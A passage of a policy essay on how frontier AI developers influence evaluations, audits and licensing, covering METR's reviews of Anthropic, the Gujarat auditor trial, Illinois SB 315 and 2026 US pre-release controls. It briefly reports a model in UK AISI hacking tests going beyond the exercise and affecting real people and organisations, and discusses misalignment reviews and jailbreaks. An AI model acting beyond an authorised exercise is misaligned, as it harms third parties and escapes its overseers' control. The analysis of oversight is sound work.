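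### What METR was allowed to see

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed several of Anthropic's safety claims in 2026. The reviews show in unusual detail how much an outside reviewer depends on the developer's evidence. They mostly concern Anthropic because it agreed to them, and they are no reason to think other developers are more open.

In February, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found the survey's sample too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had emerged since, including the results of METR's own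 tests.

By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The models scored so highly that the tests could no longer tell a capable model from a more capable one. Anthropic had to rely more on estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work. Its public report put the acceleration below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, with a higher true figure considered plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

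METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a legal duty had depended on that threshold, Anthropic could have decided whether the duty applied by choosing between two defensible readings of its own data.

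Between August and October, Anthropic provided METR with benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers for a broader study of the acceleration. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main statistical estimate was 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law had set its threshold at 1.5, whether Anthropic had crossed it would have depended on an assumption that the data could not settle.

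The public can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a safety concern if faster progress is dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

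In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have revealed a higher risk. Better access would help with the report's inadequacy, but the uncertainty about methods reflects a gap in the science.

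Heavy redaction can be avoided. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

### Tests that the developer doesn't run

Governments can build their own tests, which is the best reply to the objection that developers mark their own work. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking challenge 43 times in 2026, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of those runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, a practice it has since ended.

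The institute published a report on the episode even though it embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic. The institute had chosen the task and the number of runs, so Anthropic could not have hidden the behaviour by stopping after the first few. A public body can also keep its tasks secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them. In the earlier example, a public body could allow the fourth attempt.

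Public testers still depend on the developer for access, such as a version of the model without safeguards, and they need it early enough for the results to be useful. An institute that relies on a company's goodwill for this access may hesitate to annoy it. The European Commission has a stronger position on paper, because the AI Act lets it demand access to a model for an evaluation. The Commission also needs expertise, and its AI Office gets technical help from METR, an outside evaluator that has worked with most of the leading developers. Using an outside evaluator raises the problem of who hires it, pays it and approves its work.

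### How well a test resists influence

The definition of a capability trigger is open to influence at several stages, because someone must choose the risks, the tasks and the level that counts. Discrimination was dropped from the Code's compulsory list, which shows how a short request can remove a whole subject from testing. Company frameworks are even more exposed, because the developer alone writes the definition.

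When the developer runs the test, measurement is the trigger's weakest point. It is also weaker than measurement for a compute threshold, where an inspector with the training records could recalculate the total. Measurement becomes much stronger if a public body chooses the tasks, has legal access to the model and decides how much effort to put into eliciting its capabilities. Even then, the tester may not be able to tell what a low score means.

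A capability trigger needs fewer exemptions than a compute threshold because a harmless model should lack the capabilities being tested for. This is an advantage over size tests, which can excuse a small company with a dangerous model. The Code's exceptions to outside evaluation weaken this advantage, particularly where the developer argues that its new model is as safe as the last one.

Lawmakers can leave a compute threshold alone for years, even if it works less and less well, but a saturated capability test stops working altogether. Someone has to keep replacing the tasks and reconsidering the score that triggers regulation, and each replacement gives developers another chance to influence the result. It would probably be safest to let a public institute write the new tests and publish its reasons, with developers free to comment but not to decide. The EU has the legal powers for something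 close to this, though for now the signatories set most of their own thresholds.

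## Does outside testing remove the developer's influence?

A developer that hires an outside evaluator no longer evaluates its own work, but it usually still chooses and pays the evaluator and decides what the evaluator may see. Most outside auditing works this way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited firm hired its auditor directly in every market they knew of.

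### Why a paid examiner may be lenient

An evaluator that reports unfavorable results may lose the developer as a client. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer's future business is worth $5 million to the evaluator, and an unfavorable report creates a 50% chance of losing it. Reporting honestly then costs the evaluator $2.5 million on average. Suppose also that a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would cost the evaluator $20 million in lost work. Lying then costs $1 million on average, so the evaluator is better off financially if it lies.

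Two changes could reverse this. If someone repeats one test in five, and a repeat always exposes a false report, lying costs the evaluator at least $4 million on average. If a public authority assigns the evaluator and the developer can't switch, the evaluator loses no money by reporting honestly.

Few evaluators would be this calculating, but they can favor a developer without lying outright. They could allow a model one attempt at a task instead of four, or accept a doubtful explanation for a bad score. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests can't stay impartial even if they try.

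Competition among evaluators can make the problem worse, because the developer choosing the evaluator wants to pass. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of being lenient enough to clear a dangerous model. A developer that can approach two evaluators has a 36% chance of finding a lenient one, and with ten the chance is 89%. An evaluator that skips some of the work can also charge less than a careful one.

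Credit ratings provide some evidence that outside evaluators can be influenced by the companies that pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to both the plant and the state regulator. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate.

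But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, with 233 randomly placed under the new system and 240 left under the old one. The new system had four parts:

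- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

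Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old system raised the estimate, which drops to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

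The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole reform, so the trial can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warned that the effect might fade, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. 3ie, an organisation that supported the study, reported that Gujarat's regulator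 was changing its rules in response.

### From factories to AI models

AI evaluators have much the same reason to please their clients as Gujarat's auditors did, so the trial is a good reason to distrust evaluations when the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. It is less clear how much of the remedy would work for AI.

The payment arrangement is the easiest part to copy. A government could charge every large developer a fee and use the proceeds to pay evaluators at a fixed rate. This would require no progress in testing methods, and a developer couldn't reward a favorable report with a larger payment.

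Random assignment needs a good supply of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. Very few organisations can test a frontier model for its ability to help build a biological weapon, and some of them may already work for the developer or compete with it. Choosing at random between two or three evaluators would still stop a developer from dismissing a strict one, but it would do little to bring in new evaluators.

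Having few evaluators might help. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to lose, though they add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without regulation. But AI evaluators also have few customers. An evaluator with five clients that pay the same amount loses a fifth of its income when one leaves, so it may worry more about its reputation with developers than with the public.

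Repeat checks are also harder for AI. In Gujarat, the colleges used the same equipment as the auditors to measure the same pollutants at the same outlet, typically about ten days later. Two honest AI evaluators can disagree because they gave the model different tools or made different assumptions, as METR's wide range of estimates of Anthropic's acceleration showed. A second tester could check results on a fixed set of hacking tasks with a stated number of attempts much more easily than a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer, so a bonus for accuracy would make little sense for that kind of judgement.

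Gujarat's auditors also needed less from the plants than AI evaluators need from developers. A plant knew the audit date and could run its cleaning equipment that day, but it couldn't easily hide its chimney. A developer can hold back an unreleased model, a training record or a version without safeguards, and the evaluator may not know it exists.

### Five ways to organise outside testing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, tries to deal with several of these problems. It would have auditors examine whole companies, including their security, their internal use of models and how they make safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. The second, the near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more private information and relies less on what the company tells them.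 At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. On payment, they say only that people should urgently explore models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from greater demand for audits. Developers have the same kind of interest in their own proposals, and it is not a reason to dismiss this one.

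California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a more market-based approach. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could choose among them. Each body would write its own plan for assessing risk and submit it for approval. Certification would give the developer a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage.

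That legal protection makes the certificate valuable even if the assessment behind it is poor, so developers would have reason to look for the most lenient body. The attorney general could revoke a body's designation, for instance if it lost its independence from industry. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over its auditors, but it didn't keep them honest under the old system. The power could work better in California if officials regularly repeated some of the assessments.

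| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Access | Standards | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluation | Developer | Developer, or the evaluator's donors | By agreement | Negotiated, or the evaluator's own | Depends on the agreement |
| SB 813, as introduced | Developer, from a state-approved list | Presumably the developer | Under the body's approved plan | The body, with state approval | The body reports yearly to the state |
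| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Legal right to necessary materials | "Generally accepted" auditing standards | Developer, after redactions |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Limits on shopping for auditors | Undecided | Deep access, including staff interviews | Overseen by a non-profit with government approval | Full report to the board, and sometimes to regulators |
| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers | Goodwill in Britain, legal power in the EU | Government | Usually government |

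The strongest evidence supports changing who chooses and pays the examiner while also having someone repeat part of the work. But this evidence comes from a single trial in another industry, and it applies to the combination as a whole. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, higher fees without checks might give auditors more money for the same false reports.

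Certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence look weaker on their own, because Gujarat already had all three when its auditors were misreporting. Waiting periods, deep access and publication are plausible safeguards, but the trial didn't test them. The argument for deep access is that even an independent evaluator is unlikely to find much if it can't see the relevant evidence.

Government testers have no commercial conflict of interest, which is a good reason to prefer them where they have the staff and legal powers. But they answer to politicians, who may want good relations with a successful national company. Brundage and colleagues argue against relying only on governments, which may lack expertise and move too slowly. A government body could instead repeat a sample of the private evaluators' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

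### The Illinois audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). SB 315's audit requirement begins in January 2028 and applies to developers that have a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million.

The audit requirement predates OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, a bill from February 2025, already called for a yearly report by a "reputable third-party auditor". But companies may well have influenced the details of the later law. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, industry lobbyists had urged legislators to build a "de facto" national standard through state bills. LegiScan's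 *IL SB0315* shows that the sponsor filed four amendments between 11 and 21 May 2026, and that the Senate passed the bill on the day of the last one. This left people without a lobbyist in Springfield little time to read the amendments.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest pressure, but a developer may still replace a strict auditor the following year, and the law provides for no random assignment, central fund or repeat checks. Illinois has therefore adopted a system closer to Gujarat's old one than to its new one.

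The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. Because the developer writes its own framework, it can pass the audit by following a weak one. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessment of AI as nascent. The first auditors and their clients may therefore decide what is generally accepted.

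Access is better protected. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. These are reasonable precautions against the theft of a model, but they make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's conclusions later. The audit clause doesn't mention interviews with staff.

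The finished report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send that copy to the state. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could harm security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The attorney general can see the report on request, but apparently still with redactions. Gujarat's auditors filed their reports with the regulator as well as the plant. Illinois could do the same without making more information public, since the law already exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests.

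The penalties are also small for the largest companies. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Transformer reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in about 11 minutes. A bad audit would probably hurt a company more through publicity, customers and investors than through the fine, though that depends on how much of the report the public can read.

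### What evaluators get to see

Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant private access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

Anthropic has gone further with METR, giving its staff access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. An evaluator inside the company can look for evidence that nobody thought to hand over, and can ask an engineer what a chart leaves out. This makes it harder for the developer to shape the findings by selecting the evidence. But the arrangement depends on Anthropic's goodwill, as the UK institute's access does.

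Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

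The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company that holds dangerous models needs to enforce confidentiality, and an employee could break a sensible rule while talking to a legitimate evaluator. But even if OpenAI was right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR. A written agreement could reduce the uncertainty by stating which staff an evaluator may question, what those staff may disclose and who settles disputes. Illinois protects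 employees who report violations of its law in good faith, though an ordinary conversation with an auditor might not count as a report.

### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The White House's voluntary September accord included independent audits among its four layers of protection. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described the accord as "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

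On 3 December the six companies that had signed (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to deadlines for their commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

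A deadline is useful because a company that hasn't hired an auditor by January will have to explain why. The auditor might also be able to report bad news to the board committee rather than to the managers who hired it. But the companies choose the auditors, and none of the listed commitments names an outside body to approve the auditors or set standards for their work. The standards for the controls are also internal. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require outside assessors to have a licence.

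The companies have also given themselves four weeks to find auditors, though few are qualified. They may hire general accounting or consulting firms, which know how to check whether a company follows its procedures but may know much less about whether a model is dangerous. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors could start work a month before the companies are due to have the standards to be audited.

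## Does licensing restrain incumbents or protect them?

Licensing is the only trigger in this comparison that lets the state veto a model's release before any harm occurs. Under most of the arrangements above, the developer may release a model even if an auditor reports that it is dangerous.

Licensing also changes who is hurt by missing information. When a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer gains by hiding a bad test result. Licensing makes the developer prove that the model is safe, so the regulator can withhold approval until it sees the result. The company in the opening example, whose model helped an intruder stop a water utility's pumps, would have had to show before release that its model was unlikely to help with such an attack.

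The objection is that a licence also keeps competitors out, so the largest firms may want one.

### What a licence costs a small developer

Suppose an application costs $10 million in tests, lawyers and security measures, whatever the size of the applicant.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $40 million | $10 billion |
| Cost of the application | $10 million | $10 million |
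| Share of annual budget | 25% | 0.1% |

Waiting for approval widens the gap. If it takes six months, the small developer spends another $20 million on salaries and computers with nothing new to sell, while the large one covers its expenses with sales of its existing models.

The large developer might even profit. If there is a 10% chance that the licence drives the small developer out of business, which would bring the large one $200 million in sales, the licence is worth $20 million to the large developer on average, twice what the application costs. The licence has this value even if it makes nobody safer, which is why Stigler's theory predicts that incumbents will ask for one.

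These numbers look less alarming if only the largest training runs need a licence. A run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million in the earlier example, so a $10 million application would add about 7%. Legislators can also reduce the fee for small firms, though those firms would still have to pay for the tests. The United States, for example, waives the fee for a small company's first drug application.

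The conditions of a licence may be a bigger barrier than its cost. A new authority with few specialists would have to ask the leading developers what a safe laboratory looks like, and they would probably describe their own. If the authority then required a security team of 50 people because each of those developers had one, a company with ten staff couldn't get a licence even if its design were safer.

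### Altman's proposal and what came after

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a licensing system at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules should leave room for small companies and open-source developers. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so the established companies at the hearing disagreed.

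Critics quickly accused OpenAI of trying to protect its lead. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face compared a licence for training models to a licence for writing code. Free models were improving fast that spring, which made the accusation more plausible. But Altman's threshold would have applied to OpenAI first, and to most developers of free models only if they caught up.

OpenAI has since asked for measures other than licensing. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In 2026 the company proposed turning state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). It also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. Transformer's *A Fable about the future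 of power* reported in June that OpenAI had called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed", which is the closest the company has come to its old position.

If OpenAI wanted licensing in 2023 to keep out rivals, it dropped the idea before benefiting from it. Congress never passed a licensing law, so there was none for incumbents to capture. The change of position is weak evidence about the company's motives, since a firm that had honestly changed its mind would have acted much like one that had found preemption more useful.

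### Drug approval

American drug regulation provides the best evidence that a licensing agency can resist the companies it licenses. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period, while the company complained to her superiors. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects.

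Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, explains such behaviour in *Reputation and Power* (2010). FDA officials depended on the respect of doctors, scientists, Congress and the press. Approving a drug that maims people is a visible, irreversible mistake, and fear of making one gave officials a reason to resist pressure from companies. After thalidomide, Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

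This protection has limits. Concern for reputation makes an agency cautious but not necessarily correct, and people who die waiting for a useful drug are harder to count than people injured by a bad one. Companies have also gained some influence over the review timetable. Since 1992 they have paid fees that fund reviews, while the FDA commits to deadlines that it renegotiates with industry every five years. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

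Carpenter also showed that licensing can favour established firms without any capture. *Protection without Capture* (2004) models an honest regulator that approves the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones, because patients with no other treatment demand them most urgently. If an AI licensing authority approved the first companies to apply faster than later applicants, that alone wouldn't show that those companies had captured it.

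An AI authority might find it harder to build such a reputation. The FDA can rely on clinical trials with well-established methods, and it deals with hundreds of companies. An AI authority would have much weaker tests and perhaps five important applicants, each with millions of customers who would notice a delay. People would blame it for approving a dangerous model only if someone could trace the damage to that model.

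### Aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose these employees itself, and it also paid them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing presented it to the FAA as a small change to an existing system. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, and the officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not find out. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

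In 2020, a House committee that had investigated the crashes reported that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing had lobbied for a law that expanded delegation. The law took effect in October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash. Congress reversed course in December 2020 and gave the FAA more control over whom Boeing could appoint.

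Delegation doesn't always fail, since flying became extremely safe over the decades it has been in use. The FAA also kept its veto, and after the second crash it grounded the MAX for 20 months, which hurt Boeing far more than an ordinary fine would have.

An AI authority would have even more reason to delegate, because developers employ so many of the people who can test a frontier model. If the authority let developers run the tests and checked only the paperwork, its licences would depend on the developer-run evaluations described earlier. The public might trust those evaluations more simply because an official had signed them.

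### Licensing without a licensing law

In 2026, the US government began deciding when some AI models could be released, although Congress had not passed a licensing law. In *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank with little sympathy for President Trump, but people on the right have made similar complaints.

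On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer also helps choose those partners.

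A clause in the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licensing system. Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created one anyway without a statute authorizing it.

Industry seems to have influenced the length of the review. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. The signed order allowed 30. The companies probably got part of what they wanted, though an administration that dislikes regulation could have shortened the period without much persuasion.

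Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed an actual licence requirement. It told Anthropic by letter that the company needed an export licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening.

The government feared that users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger. The company had reviewed a demonstration that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it found that other public models could detect them too. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing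 with the vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that officials gave it their evidence only verbally, so outsiders have little evidence to assess.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. People who use Fable over the internet also never receive the model itself, so their access is hard to describe as an export.

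Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick during the talks that followed. In late June the department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and both models were fully available again by 1 July. According to DW, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for its present and future models. He said the department could reimpose them.

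While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, but objected that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It released the model broadly on 9 July, a day after news that the administration had given its approval.

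OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August) that the action against Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. The sums involved make that believable. Anthropic was earning $47 billion a year in the spring, so losing all its sales would cost it about $129 million a day. It lost only two models for 19 days, so the real cost was smaller, but probably still far above the $1 million Illinois can seek for a first violation.

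### A framework that only participants can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework around 1 August and decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, and companies not invited to the meetings remained uninformed, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the text in September. The government responded on 30 October by withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Of these records, 28 were messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could use a model before release. The government said it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists, so the developers seem to have supplied the candidates for early access.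 It is impossible to tell how many candidates officials turned down.

Tom Chavez, who founds and funds start-ups, argued in evidence for Protect Democracy that "a secret regime structurally favors incumbents over new entrants", because newcomers can't read the rules that established companies already know (*Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026). He has an interest in the matter, since his companies build on frontier models, but he wasn't asking for weaker rules. He had run data companies under strict privacy laws and thought that public rules had created new businesses, including some of his own.

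The exact hacking tasks should stay secret because developers could otherwise train for them, but that doesn't justify hiding which abilities bring a model under review or how officials choose the trusted partners. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government published the key lengths covered by encryption export rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. Under the June order, officials may share their assessments with developers, so the firms that would gain most from knowing the threshold may be the ones that learn it.

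### Bargaining in private

The events of June don't look like the kind of capture Stigler described. The government acted against one leading developer over its objections, then delayed another's main product. Anthropic's lobbyists evidently failed to prevent the order. A company also can't easily plan around a rule that officials haven't written down.

But the government may not have chosen its target on safety grounds alone. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that any regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power, and Conner later made a similar argument from the left. A developer that fears this has good reason to seek favour with the president, and one that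 succeeds may get its models approved sooner than a safer rival.

The settlement also gave Anthropic a part in writing future rules. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the company promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and hoped it would become the basis of rules "for the whole industry". Quartz (2026) reported that the scale would score how much extra ability a jailbreak gives, how broad that ability is, and how easily someone could find the jailbreak and use it as a weapon. These are sensible things to measure, and the companies know a great deal about them.

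Amazon, however, is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that a jailbreak report from Amazon had apparently prompted the government's action. Amazon and Anthropic, whose model was restricted, may now decide together what counts as a serious jailbreak, and small developers have no obvious place in those talks.

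Outsiders cannot check whether these companies have changed the framework in their favour, because they have no published drafts to compare, as they did with the EU AI Act. Letting officials decide in secret can sometimes restrain a firm, but it probably invites more private bargaining than a published rule would, because the officials have more to offer and fewer people can see what they accept in return.

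### Licensing at the four points of influence

A well-staffed authority that must give public reasons for its decisions can probably resist firms better through licensing than through any other trigger. If the authority lacks staff or doesn't have to give reasons, licensing is the trigger most worth capturing, because a firm that influences licensing decisions can keep competitors off the market.

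A licensing rule sets who must apply, usually by a compute threshold or a capability test, and what conditions they must meet. Incumbents have more to gain from shaping the conditions. These would be harder to use against newcomers if they specified results, such as a model's failure to break into a defended network, rather than the size of a security team.

Licensing can make measurement very strong, because an applicant that hides evidence gets no licence. Boeing's case shows how an agency can lose that advantage by letting the applicant's employees judge the evidence.

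Exemptions can let companies get around the regulator's veto. While Kelsey was holding up thalidomide, Merrell gave some 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors under an exemption for research. Early release to trusted partners could become a similar gap in AI. A developer's own use of a model it never releases could become another, because the June order ties the government's access to a planned release.

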